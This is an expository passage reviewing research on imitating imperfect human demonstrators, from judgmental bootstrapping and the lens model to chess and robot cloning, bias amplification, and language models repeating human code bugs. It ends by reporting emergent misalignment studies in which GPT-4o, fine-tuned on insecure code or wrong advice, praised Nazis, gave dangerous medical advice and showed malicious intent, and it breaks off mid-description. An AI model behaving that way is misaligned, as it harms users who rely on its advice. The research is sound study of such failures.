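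Several newer studies measure how models make their own choices rather than how they interpret people. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that two of the models it tested, one of them from DeepSeek, almost always chose the option with the highest expected value in a gambling task, while people's choices varied more. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that a simple model of risky choice predicted the choices of reasoning models considerably better than those of conversational models.

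Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found a more mixed pattern in economic and financial decisions. Larger or more advanced models gave more humanlike answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. Telling the models to decide rationally reduced their biases. A developer using a model to interpret a work log might want to give it the opposite instruction, telling it that the clerks were busy, that nobody rewarded them for checking, and that they may have skipped a check only because it was tedious.

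## Models of expert judges that outperform the judges

Copying people's judgements with a formula is simpler than inferring what they want (reward inference). Since the 1960s, researchers have found that the formula often does better than the person it copies. In this method, called judgmental bootstrapping, a researcher collects an expert's past judgements and the recorded facts the expert had about each case (the cues), and fits a weighted sum of the cues to the judgements. The researcher then uses the formula instead of the expert to judge new cases. This is behavioural cloning with a very small model, and the fitting does not use the cases' outcomes.

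### Production managers

Bowman (1963), in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*, studied managers who repeatedly decided how much to produce and how many people to employ. Bowman derived rules from the managers' past decisions and compared the rules with what the managers had done. The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, describes the results for four companies, which made ice cream, chocolate, candy and paint. At three of them, following the rule would have improved on the managers' decisions.

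*Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making* (Kunreuther, 1969) tested the idea at an electronics firm. When managers knew little about future sales, a plan based on their average past behaviour did considerably better than their actual plans. According to Armstrong, the firm could have held 25 percent less stock while improving its service.

Bowman explained this by the shape of the costs. Producing slightly too much or too little costs a firm very little, but large misses are expensive. Remus (1974), in *Utilization of an Executive Decision Game to Test Bowman's Managerial Coefficient Theory*, sets out the algebra. If the extra cost of a decision grows with the square of its distance from the best level, then

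average extra cost = *c* × (bias² + variance)

Here bias is the distance between the manager's average decision and the best one, variance measures the decisions' scatter around their average, and *c* is a constant. Following the average rule removes the variance and leaves the bias. Suppose the best output is 100 crates a day, and a manager averages 105 with a standard deviation of 10. The squared bias is 25 and the variance is 100, so the rule removes 80 percent of the extra cost. If the manager averages 120 with the same standard deviation, the rule removes only 20 percent.

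Bowman believed that experienced managers have little bias and lose money mainly by being erratic. Later experiments only partly supported this. Remus cites two analyses of a simulated production task in which both bias and erratic decisions raised costs. Remus also studied a class of 107 students who each ran a firm in a business simulation. The less successful students were more erratic, but their decisions also departed further, on average, from the rules Remus derived from the players' behaviour. The students were beginners, and their bias shrank as they played, so Bowman's claim may still hold for people with years of practice.

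### Clinicians and admissions committees

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reports the best-documented test. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had judged 861 psychiatric patients from their 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, rating each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of those scores to each clinician's ratings. He could then compare both the clinicians' ratings and the models' predictions with the patients' actual diagnoses.

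The average clinician's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the average model's correlated 0.31. The gain was small, but 86 percent of the models were more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72 percent of the comparisons. The model of a poor judge was still poor, though. The least accurate clinician had a correlation of 0.14, and that clinician's model had one of 0.16.

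Robyn Dawes found a similar result for admissions to a psychology PhD programme at the University of Oregon in 1971. Dawes (1979) reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that the admissions committee's ratings of students correlated 0.19 with the ratings faculty later gave the same students. For a model of the committee, the correlation was 0.25. But the committee had kept changing its rating scale, which left only 23 of 111 students for the comparison, so the difference could easily be chance. Armstrong describes the study differently, with a model about twice as accurate as the committee, but the sample of 19 students in that account is no more convincing.

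### The lens model equation

Goldberg explained the pattern with the lens model equation, which splits a judge's accuracy into parts:

accuracy of judge = *G* *R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Accuracy here means the correlation between judgements and outcomes. The other terms are:

- *G*, how closely the judge's weighting of the cues matches the best weighting;
- *R*ₑ, how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome;
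- *R*ₛ, how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge, and so roughly how consistently the judge applies one weighting;
- *C*, how far the judge's departures from that weighting anticipate the part of the outcome that the best weighted sum misses.

The model applies the judge's weighting with perfect consistency, so its accuracy is *G* *R*ₑ. If the judge's departures from it are noise, *C* is zero and the judge's accuracy is *G* *R*ₑ *R*ₛ. The model is then more accurate than the judge whenever *G* is positive and *R*ₛ is below one.

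If *R*ₑ is 0.7 and *R*ₛ is 0.8, a judge with a good weighting (*G* = 0.9) scores 0.50 and the model of that judge scores 0.63. A judge with a bad weighting (*G* = 0.4) scores 0.22 and the model scores 0.28. Both models are 25 percent more accurate than their judges because fitting removes the judges' inconsistency. But fitting also keeps each judge's weighting, so the bad judge's model is still far less accurate than the good judge.

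A judge can beat the model if *C* exceeds 0.29 in the first case or 0.13 in the second. The second threshold is lower because consistency adds less accuracy when the weighting is bad.

Goldberg's clinicians averaged 0.68 for *G*, 0.46 for *R*ₑ, 0.77 for *R*ₛ and 0.08 for *C*. Multiplying the first two gives the model's score of 0.31. The clinicians' inconsistency reduces this to 0.24, and their departures from their own weighting add back about 0.05, for a total close to their actual score of 0.28. Some of what was left out of the model as noise was therefore real skill, but it added less accuracy than inconsistency took away.

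Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians gave an accuracy of 0.35, better than modelling a typical clinician. Fitting a model to the averaged ratings lowered accuracy slightly, to 0.33. Averaging removed much of the clinicians' inconsistency but kept their skill, and neural networks trained on many people's decisions can benefit from the same averaging.

### How often the copy wins

In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer (1981) combined this kind of analysis with evidence on how the terms vary together in practice. He concluded that bootstrapping improves judgements slightly "under almost any realistic task conditions", and that people can safely use it without any record of outcomes. Most workplace logs lack outcome labels, so this result is attractive to developers. But it implies only that the model will be slightly better than the judge, who may be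 bad.

Armstrong found eleven studies that compared the accuracy of experts with that of models of those experts. The models did better in eight, tied in two and did worse in one. In some of the eight, the researchers had used far too many cues or too few cases, which makes the result more impressive.

Rescaling the data reversed the result of one study. Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to use five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. As Dawes recounts, the officers classified 74 percent of the firms correctly, and models of the officers classified 72 percent correctly. Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, which had very lopsided distributions, and 72 percent of the models beat their officers. How a developer represents a log could matter just as much.

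The usual size of the gain is harder to establish. Karelaia and Hogarth (2008), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, analysed lens model statistics from 249 tasks studied over about five decades. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* later objected that earlier meta-analyses had not properly corrected for problems such as measurement error, which may have biased their estimates.

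### What the experts contribute

Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested whether the model outperforms the expert because it keeps the expert's knowledge and leaves out the lapses. They replaced the experts' weights with weights of random size, after putting all the cues on a common scale. Each cue still counted in the direction that common sense suggested. They built 10,000 such models for each of five tasks. The table shows the average correlation with the true outcome.

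| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Student grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

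Random weights did about as well as the experts' weights, and equal weights did better on every task. The experts' weighting of the cues therefore added little. Dawes argues that people are good at knowing which cues matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them.

The ellipse task shows that a weighted sum can outperform human judges even when it has the wrong form. The experimenters gave each ellipse a value that depended on products of its size, shape and colour, which no weighted sum could match exactly. After 11 days of practice with feedback, people were still less accurate than simple models of their own judgements.

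This tolerance holds only if each cue counts in the right direction, but the choices of the clerk who skips 80 percent of the receipt checks point in the wrong direction.

### Facts outside the record

A model can't use information that its cues leave out. The psychologist Paul Meehl called such information "broken leg cues". Armstrong gives the example of a formula for betting on horses that includes nothing about their health. It would do badly if a horse had a broken leg, though anyone looking at the horse would see the problem.

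Armstrong adds that no researcher had found this to be a serious problem. But many of the studies gave the experts only the cues that went into the model, so this is weaker reassurance than it seems. Goldberg's clinicians, for example, saw questionnaire scores and never met the patients. A clerk who remembers a worrying phone call from a supplier has information that a model built from the records lacks.

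Models did worse than the judges in only one study in Armstrong's review, possibly because they copied the judges' mistake. Interviewers assessed 26,197 conscripts to the Israeli military, and their overall ratings correlated 0.230 with the conscripts' later disciplinary records. The correlation was 0.216 for models built from six narrower ratings. Armstrong points out that the interviewers gave credit for independence, which one wouldn't expect to predict good discipline, and that the models applied this mistaken rule consistently.

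The lens model equation suggests another explanation. A mistaken weighting lowers the accuracy of both the judge and the model. If the model's accuracy is positive, the judge can be more accurate than the model only if *C* is positive. The interviewers' overall ratings probably contained something useful that the six scores missed.

### Errors that experts share

In a study published in 1917 and described by Armstrong, experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. They largely agreed with one another, and a model of a typical expert matched their ratings closely, but its predictions had little relation to the actual yield. The experts shared the mistake of putting too much weight on the length of the ear, so studying more of them would not have revealed it.

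Fifteen psychiatrists made a similar error when they predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions correlated 0.49 with how suspicious a patient seemed, but suspiciousness barely correlated with actual assaults. Cronbach and Gleser wrote in 1965, in a passage Goldberg quotes, that a model corrects for fluctuations in attention and for the quirks of individual judges, but not for misconceptions the judges share.

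Shared shortcuts have the same effect as shared misconceptions, even when the workers know better. Suppose clerks rate how risky each invoice is, and two unrelated cues matter equally, the size of the invoice and whether the supplier has recently changed its bank details. The bank details are on a second screen that none of the clerks open. With *R*ₑ at 0.7, relying on one of the two cues makes *G* 0.71. A clerk with an *R*ₛ of 0.8 has an accuracy of 0.40, and a model of that clerk has 0.49. Averaging the ratings of a thousand such clerks also gives about 0.49. The best weighting would reach 0.70, but it can't be worked out from the clerks' ratings.

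Even this partial improvement may not occur with the skipped receipt checks. Production managers sometimes made too much and sometimes too little, so following their average cancelled many of their errors. Clerks who skip a useful check always err in the same direction, so averaging their decisions doesn't remove the error.

Armstrong recommends modelling the most successful experts, which works if someone knows who they are. Goldberg found no reliable way to identify them without knowing outcomes. The clinicians' consistency was unrelated to their accuracy, and agreement with the group average didn't reliably identify the best judges either. A developer who keeps only the logs of the steadiest or most typical clerks may therefore select those who take the shared shortcut most regularly. Audit results would be more useful because they could show that invoices with new bank details are often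 wrong, even if no clerk had ever opened the second screen.

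## Imitation experiments with demonstrators of known skill

Neural networks that copy people can outperform them, as linear models of judges do, if copying removes errors that vary from person to person. Researchers need to know how good the demonstrators were to tell whether a network has improved on them or picked up their faults. Chess is convenient because every regular player has a rating.

### Chess models trained on weaker players

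Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained three networks on games from the website Lichess. The first network's training data included only games by players rated up to 1000, the second's up to 1300 and the third's up to 1500. Each network learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. Its input did not include the rules or a view of the board. A network lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

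The researchers rated the networks by playing them against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three reduced levels. When the networks almost always played their most likely move (a sampling temperature of 0.001), the ones trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The third network did not surpass the players it was trained on.

Zhang and colleagues proved that this kind of improvement requires a low temperature. If all the players face the same positions equally often, a perfect clone that samples its moves is an equal mixture of the players. Its average score is the average of theirs, so it can't beat the best of them. At a low temperature, the clone instead plays the move the players collectively favour, in effect taking a vote.

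For the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23 to 30 percent. The average chance of winning, as Stockfish estimated it, rose from 37.8 to 40.0 percent. Most of this gain came from a small number of positions, presumably ones where a minority of players blunder.

The third network may have failed to improve because its players' moves were less varied. In common positions, players in the stronger groups differed less in their moves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a noisy 1500, but a 1500 doesn't play like a noisy 2000. This is plausible, but three networks are not much evidence. The other two also stopped near 1500, which may be the limit for networks of this size that aren't given the board position.

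### Why the errors have to differ

Suppose 30 percent of players find the best move in some position, and 7 percent choose each of ten bad moves. A clone that always picks the most likely move will play the best one, although most players miss it. But if 40 percent of players choose the same bad move, the clone will play that move every time.

In every case where Zhang and colleagues prove that a clone improves on its demonstrators, the errors are random. Either one player sometimes moves at random, or several players each play perfectly in some positions and randomly in the others. Skipped receipt checks are more like the trap, because a clerk can fail to check a receipt in only one way, so the omissions aren't spread across many alternatives.

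In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three ways a model can outperform everyone it copies. They call the chess result "skill denoising" and reproduce it with simulated writers who wrote about invented people and places. Each writer knew a fixed share of the facts and got the rest wrong independently of the other writers. After training on text from 100 writers who each knew only a fifth of the facts, a small language model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to the writers'.

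Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share misconceptions, in which case a vote may fail. A model can still outperform its sources if people produce more of the data in areas they know well, which the taxonomy calls skill selection. For two people, *a* and *b*, a clone that samples can beat both only if

E[(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)(*g*ₐ − *g*ᵦ)] > 0

Here *r* is how well each person does in a given situation, *g* is that person's share of the records of that situation, and E is the average over situations. Suppose one clerk checks every domestic invoice and no foreign ones, and another does the reverse. On an equal mix, each would check half. If each handles 90 percent of the kind they check, a clone of the two will check 90 percent of all invoices, even without a low temperature. If they share both kinds equally, the clone will check only half.

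In the simulations, a model trained on enough specialised writers reached nearly perfect accuracy, although each writer knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts. However, the errors seem to have varied from writer to writer, so the simulations did not test a misconception shared by all writers.

Office logs may not meet the condition for selection, because people who skip checks work faster. Suppose half the clerks in an office check every invoice and approve 100 a day, while the other half check none and approve 200. A clone trained on all their logs will skip two thirds of the checks. A developer could correct this by giving each clerk equal weight, but that would also reduce the weight of people who are fast because they are good.

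In the third route, skill generalization, a model combines facts when no single writer knew all of them. A larger model correctly answered 34 percent of questions that required joining two writers' facts, compared with 20 percent for simple guessing rules. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it correctly answered more than 60 percent. A similar process might help with a shortcut that everyone takes, if a model could work out the value of the missing step from other things it had learned, but that is much harder than joining two stated facts.

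### Robots trained on better and worse operators

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared clones of operators with different levels of skill. Two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators remotely controlled a simulated robot arm, and each gave 50 demonstrations of each task. The table shows how often the clones succeeded at moving a can into a bin and at fitting a square nut onto a rod. The clones with memory used recent history as well as the current situation.

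| Operators | Demonstrations | Can, no memory | Can, with memory | Nut, no memory | Nut, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 100 | 57% | 92% | 22% | 39% |
| Adequate | 100 | 72% | 95% | 27% | 45% |
| Experienced | 100 | 83% | 99% | 59% | 66% |
| Inexperienced and experienced | 200 | 76% | 100% | 47% | 73% |

Clones of better operators did better in every column. Adding the inexperienced operators' demonstrations to the experienced operators' hurt the clones without memory but helped those with it. It also doubled the amount of data, which may explain the improvement. On the nut task, clones with memory succeeded 84 percent of the time when trained on 200 demonstrations from a single experienced operator, so more good data would have helped more than the inexperienced operators' data did.

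These success rates measure how well the clones performed and don't measure whether they repeated particular habits. The weaker operators were slower but presumably completed the tasks, so a clone that drops the nut isn't copying an operator who dropped it.

A smaller test by Mandlekar and colleagues comes closer to measuring repetition. From each of 100 starting positions, one operator recorded a success and a deliberate failure in which they threw the can out of the bin. Half the demonstrations were failures, but the clones failed only 36 percent of the time without memory and 30 percent with it. This filtering is modest and may be overstated, because the researchers reported the best version from each training run.

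Three other algorithms also received outcome labels for these demonstrations. Two did worse than cloning, succeeding 45 and 6 percent of the time, and the third did slightly better, at 75 percent. These algorithms made poor use of the labels, which should in principle let a learner avoid throwing the can away.

Choosing between versions of a clone was also difficult. In the main tests, the version that best predicted held-out demonstrations succeeded 10 to 100 percent less often than the best version. A developer with only a log would have to use roughly this kind of prediction test to choose.

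### A small bias that grew

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes a neural network that amplified a human bias. Fifty people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The network, trained on their 5,000 answers, classified 65 percent of new groups as more sad.

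To find out why, Glickman and Sharot trained the same network on other labels. When the labels were correct except for a few switched to "more sad", which brought the share of "more sad" labels to 53 percent, the network output "more sad" 53 percent of the time. When the labels were random but 53 percent were "more sad", it output "more sad" every time. The bias in the labels was the same size in both cases, so the noise caused the difference.

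The mechanism is probably the same one that sharpens a clone. If the labels have nothing to do with the faces, "more sad" is the better guess for every picture, so a network that always gives the likelier answer will never say "more happy". People's real judgements were between correct and random, and the amplification they produced was between that of correct labels and that of random ones.

Taking the most likely action helped in chess because the most popular move was often good. With the faces, it increased the bias because people leaned slightly towards the same mistake in difficult cases. A shortcut that clerks take only slightly more than half the time could become more frequent in an agent's work in the same way.

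The bias then spread back to people. New participants judged each group of faces, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Before they saw any of the network's answers, they answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. Once they began seeing them, their first answers were "more sad" 56.3 percent of the time on average, and 61.4 percent in the final block. A separate group who saw other people's answers showed no significant change.

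People changed their answer in 33 percent of disagreements with the network when they believed it was an AI, but in only 17 percent when the researchers told them it was another person. In a second experiment, people judged the direction of moving dots, and an accurate algorithm made them more accurate, so good habits can also spread this way.

An employee who reviews an agent's approvals might similarly get used to approving invoices without opening the receipts, and the employee's log would then carry the habit into the next round of training. Glickman and Sharot followed the loop only from people to the network and back to people. Judging faces seen for half a second is also much more ambiguous than deciding whether to open a receipt, so an experienced clerk might be harder to influence.

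### Situations the log never covered

A clone can also do worse than its demonstrators because its mistakes put it in unfamiliar situations. Suppose an agent opens the wrong supplier's account. The clerks rarely did this, so the log contains few examples of how to recover, and the agent is more likely to make another mistake. This is known as compounding error.

Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step and, once it has gone wrong, gets every later step wrong. Over a 20-step task, it will get about 2 steps wrong on average, compared with 0.2 if it always recovered at once. Over 40 steps, it will get about 7 wrong, so doubling the length of the task almost quadruples the number of wrong steps.

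Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that the severity of imitation error depends on the type of action. When actions are discrete, such as words or chess moves, earlier theorems show that error grows at most polynomially with the length of the task. Foster and colleagues found in 2024 that training with the logarithmic penalty used in ordinary behavioural cloning can sometimes eliminate the effect of length.

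When actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the error can grow exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this can happen even if the expert is consistent and the physical system naturally damps small disturbances. In their proof, the demonstrations fit two possible systems equally well. Any smooth, simple policy that imitates the expert closely will be unstable in at least one of them. The result also covers reward inference and other methods that learn only from recorded demonstrations.

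More complex policies can avoid the problem in these damped systems. A policy can predict several actions at once and carry them out before looking again, or it can be a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. In the researchers' simulation, diffusion policies did better than ordinary cloning, and carrying out four or eight actions at a time improved them further. Simple cloning also works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. If the system itself amplifies disturbances, however, no method that learns only from arbitrary expert demonstrations can rule out exponentially growing errors.

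Most office work consists of discrete actions, such as choosing a button or typing a word, so the milder results probably apply. Mouse positions are nearly continuous, but a click a few pixels off usually still lands on the button. The finding about wide coverage suggests developers should be careful about deleting mistakes from a log, because a clerk who opens the wrong account and goes back gives the agent an example of how to recover.

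Shortcuts create a similar gap in the data. Suppose one invoice in a hundred overcharges the firm and clerks open a fifth of the receipts. A log of 1,000 invoices will contain about two examples of what to do when a receipt doesn't match. If the developer makes the finished agent open every receipt, it will find about ten mismatches per 1,000 invoices, but it will have seen only those two handled. Removing the shortcut doesn't teach the agent what the clerks would have shown it by checking every receipt.

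### Ranking demonstrations

Some methods try to filter out bad behaviour by learning which demonstrations are better. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two, T-REX and D-REX. In T-REX, people rank demonstrations, the algorithm infers a reward function that agrees with the rankings, and an agent then practises to maximise it. If the reward keeps rising beyond the best demonstration, the agent may outperform every demonstrator.

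If most clerks skip the receipt check, what the agent learns depends on who ranks the sessions and what they know. A manager with audit results might rank the few careful sessions highest, and the agent could then learn to check receipts, but a manager who sees only how many invoices each clerk approved would probably rank those sessions lowest.

D-REX makes the rankings automatically. It trains a clone to imitate the demonstrators, adds increasing amounts of random behaviour to the clone, and assumes that the noisier versions are worse. This assumption is reasonable for a robot learning to walk, but it can fail when the demonstrators take shortcuts. Suppose an agent's only choice is whether to check an invoice, and its clone skips 80 percent of checks. If the clone acts at random half the time, it skips 65 percent, and if it always acts at random, it skips 50 percent, so adding noise makes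 it check more often. D-REX would rank the version that skips 80 percent as the best, learn a reward that favours skipping checks, and amplify the shortcut.

### Estimating who is skilled

A log usually records who did each piece of work, and Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use this to estimate skill without rankings or labels. Their method, ILEED, assumes that there is one best policy and that everyone mixes it with random behaviour:

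P(*a*) = ρπ\*(*a*) + (1 − ρ)/*n*

Here π\* is the best policy, *n* is the number of possible actions and ρ is the person's expertise, which may vary with the situation. At ρ = 1 the person follows the best policy, and at ρ = 0 they choose actions at random. The algorithm searches for the policy and the levels of expertise that together make the log most probable.

ILEED works well when people's errors fit this description. In one simulated maze, where nine of ten demonstrators acted almost entirely at random, the agent trained with ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for ordinary cloning. On the robot nut task, using the same human demonstrations as Mandlekar and colleagues, the ILEED agent succeeded 66 percent of the time on average, compared with 62 percent for cloning with memory. ILEED also correctly ranked five groups of human chess players by skill, using only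 their moves in endgames with kings and pawns.

A shared shortcut would make ILEED misestimate expertise. Suppose several clerks skip 80 percent of checks and one careful colleague skips 10 percent. With two actions, the model constrains everyone's skip rate to lie between 50 percent, the rate from choosing at random, and the best policy's rate. It can therefore treat the clerks as skilled and the colleague as random, or the reverse. If all the logs are the same length, two such clerks are enough to make the first explanation fit better, and ILEED would then give the careful colleague the lowest expertise.

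Experts who skip 80 percent of the time produce the same log as less expert people who follow an "always skip" policy imperfectly, so an agent trained on that log could learn to skip anywhere from 80 to 100 percent of the time. Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge this general ambiguity and prove that it disappears under certain conditions on how skills relate across situations, but those conditions still assume that people's errors are random.

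*Good Better Best* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2023) also treats low skill as a noisier version of high skill. Its method drops demonstrations it judges worse than the agent's current policy. A widely shared shortcut is consistent, so it would probably pass this filter, while unusual but careful work might not.

### Separating two kinds of behaviour

Pan and colleagues' own method, LEOS-IL, treats each person's log as a mixture of good and bad actions. It drops the assumption that bad actions are random, so they may follow a pattern that everyone shares. It assumes that people differ only in their proportion of good actions.

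The algorithm learns to guess which person produced each action. Suppose one clerk checks 5 percent of invoices and another checks 15 percent. If their logs are equally long, an approval with a check is three times as likely to come from the second clerk, while an approval without one is slightly more likely to come from the first. The algorithm uses such differences to sort the actions into two groups. It then uses the groups to estimate each person's share of good actions, and repeats both steps. The differences don't show which group is good, so an expert has to judge at least one example.

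The agent then practises in a simulator, using the estimated quality of each action as its reward, while the algorithm keeps refining its estimates. Pan and colleagues tested this on simulated walking and swimming robots. They built the logs of six artificial demonstrators by mixing actions from a fully trained controller and a partly trained one.

| Test | Good actions per demonstrator | Accuracy before practice | Precision before practice | Accuracy after practice | Precision after practice |
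|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed skill | 10% to 90% | 99.9% to 100% | 99.9% to 100% | 99.9% to 100% | 99.9% to 100% |
| All weak and similar | 5% to 15% | 86% to 97% | 43% to 79% | 98% to 100% | 88% to 99.9% |

Precision is the share of actions labelled good that were good. It is more useful than accuracy when all the demonstrators are weak, because only a tenth of the actions in that test were good, so labelling every action bad would be 90 percent accurate. Before practice, up to 57 percent of the actions that the algorithm labelled good were bad, but practice corrected most of these errors. On the four-legged robot, the final agent earned a reward of about 5,900, compared with about 1,500 for ordinary cloning.

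The results depended on settings that a firm would find hard to choose. One was the assumed share of good actions. When the researchers set it to 20 percent instead of the true 10 percent, the four-legged robot's reward fell to about 1,800. The test also used demonstrators who were both weak and similar to one another, so it doesn't show how much each trait contributed to the difficulty. The method relies on differences between demonstrators, so it would not work at all if they were exactly alike.

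In principle, LEOS-IL could filter out a shortcut that most clerks take most of the time. It would need clerks who skip checks at different rates, because if every clerk skipped 80 percent of checks, knowing who did the work wouldn't help identify the shortcut. It would also need some examples of the check to learn from, someone who can correctly say that checking is better, and a realistic copy of the firm's software for the agent to practise in.

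Real clerks differ in many ways besides how often they check receipts. One may use keyboard shortcuts while another uses the mouse, or one may handle foreign suppliers. These differences could identify a clerk much more reliably than a few extra checks, so the algorithm might sort the log into keyboard work and mouse work rather than by how often clerks check. An expert then asked to approve one example could easily end up labelling all the mouse work as good.

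## Language models trained on flawed human work

The language models behind most AI agents first learn to imitate human writers. Developers train them to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of human writing, mistakes included. Public code is the part of that collection most like a workplace trace. Programmers save successive versions of a program, so the record contains their bugs and, often much later, the corrections. A correction works as an outcome label because it shows that someone judged the earlier line to be wrong.

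### Bugs copied from public code

Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, tested whether models repeat the bugs in their training data. They took 16,899 single-statement bugs from open-source Java projects, such as a wrong number or a call to the wrong function, along with the programmers' fixes. The models had all learned code mainly from a public collection, so the researchers could check approximately which versions of the code each model had seen.

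Each model received the code leading up to the faulty line and continued it five times. The completions matched the bug far more often than the fix, regardless of whether the training data contained either one. They matched the bug most often when the training data contained only the bug. Training data with only the fix raised matches with the fix slightly or not at all. Models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters gave similar results.

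The researchers also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two versions. A model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in a line, and researchers can combine these into a score in several ways. The table shows how often two such scores favoured the fix in a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Versions in the training data | Share of pairs | Lowest token probability favours the fix | Geometric mean favours the fix |
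|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 76% | 57% |
| Both | 13% | 73% | 51% |
| Only the fix | 14% | 68% | 62% |
| Only the bug | 7% | 78% | 44% |

The geometric mean moves towards whichever version the model has seen, but the lowest token probability favours the fix in every row. Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that the models have in some sense learned that the fix is better but still write the bug.

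Much of this gap may arise because the probability of writing a whole line is the product of all its token probabilities, not just the lowest. Suppose the buggy line has three tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, and the fixed line has 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4. The fix has the higher minimum, but the model will write the bug with probability 0.16 and the fix with probability 0.05. Fixes also tend to be longer than bugs, which makes an exact match less likely. The lowest token probability could still help a developer choose among several completions, as the researchers suggest, but it doesn't predict what the model will write.

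A model may write a bug for reasons other than having seen it in training. Bugs that appeared in the training data without their fixes had survived for an average of 14,152 commits (saved changes to the project), compared with 6,169 for all the bugs. Bugs that last so long are probably hard to notice, and a model might write them without having seen them. Even when neither the bug nor its fix was in the data, the models wrote the bug more often than the fix. They seem to make some of the same mistakes as programmers because those mistakes look natural in context.

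Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, using 546 bugs and seven models that are now several generations old. On average, the models produced 149 completions resembling the bug and 151 resembling the fix. GPT-4o wrote the historical bug exactly in 152 cases and the fix exactly in 151.

The paper's headline finding is that 44 percent of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, but the rates it lists for the seven models range from 15 to 83 percent and average 37 percent. GPT-4o has the highest rate, possibly because the bugs come from a popular benchmark that many websites have copied. Guo and colleagues did not check what was in the training data, so some of the identical bugs may be a model's own mistakes.

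Generating several completions and choosing the one most similar to the others made the results more consistent but did not significantly reduce the errors. This method can't remove a mistake that most of the completions share.

### Testing only where people went wrong

Both studies have a selection problem, because every test line is one that a programmer got wrong. Suppose programmers write 9,000 easy lines and get 1 percent of them wrong, and write 1,000 tricky lines and get 60 percent of them wrong. They make 690 errors, 600 of them on tricky lines. A clone that reproduces these error rates perfectly will also get 6.9 percent of all lines wrong, but it will get 52 percent wrong if a researcher tests it only on the 690 lines where programmers erred.

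The clone neither amplified nor filtered the programmers' errors, though its 52 percent error rate could suggest either. That rate is much higher than the programmers' overall rate of 6.9 percent, but it is also about half their rate on the test lines, all of which they got wrong.

Guo and colleagues partly addressed this by testing the models on ordinary lines from the same files, matched by type of statement. GPT-4 reproduced 30 percent of the ordinary lines exactly, compared with 12 percent of the fixes. The models did worse on lines where people had made mistakes, but this could be because those lines are harder for everyone. A better test would be to have a new group of programmers complete the same lines and compare their error rate with the models'.

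A firm could make the same mistake by testing an agent only on past invoices where an audit found an overpayment. In the invoice example, every overpayment comes from a skipped check, so the clerk skipped the check on all of these invoices. An agent that perfectly copied the clerk's overall skip rate of 80 percent would skip the check on 80 percent of them and appear to have improved on the clerk.

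Most of these bugs are also accidental mistakes rather than shortcuts. The studies are therefore good evidence that models can repeat specific human mistakes, but they don't measure how often a model skips a step that people found tedious.

### From bad advice to bad conduct

Training on flawed work might also change how a model behaves in other tasks. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in response to questions unrelated to code. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

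*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, extended the experiment to advice. The researchers chose eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each, then a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to every question. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer and gave them 44 unrelated prompts. They counted a response as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

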